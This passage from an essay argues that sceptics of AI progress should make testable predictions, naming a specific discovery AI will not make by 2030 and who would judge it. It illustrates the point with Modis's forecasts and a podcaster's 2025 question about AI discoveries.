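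Sceptics can avoid being wrong in similar ways. Every growth curve in a finite world levels off eventually, so a prediction that AI progress will level off can't be tested unless it specifies when, or at what level. Modis did specify levels, so we could see that his ceilings for computer chips and internet use were far too low. The objection that AI lacks "real" understanding can't be tested either if no performance could count as evidence of understanding. Sceptics also protect their view from evidence when they decide, each time AI succeeds at a task, that the task never required much intelligence.

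In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a better sceptical question, namely why language models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. The objection was fair at the time, and it made clear what believers needed to produce. Within twenty months, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A sceptic today could pose an equally good challenge by naming a discovery in biology or medicine that AI will not make by 2030, and saying who should judge whether it has.
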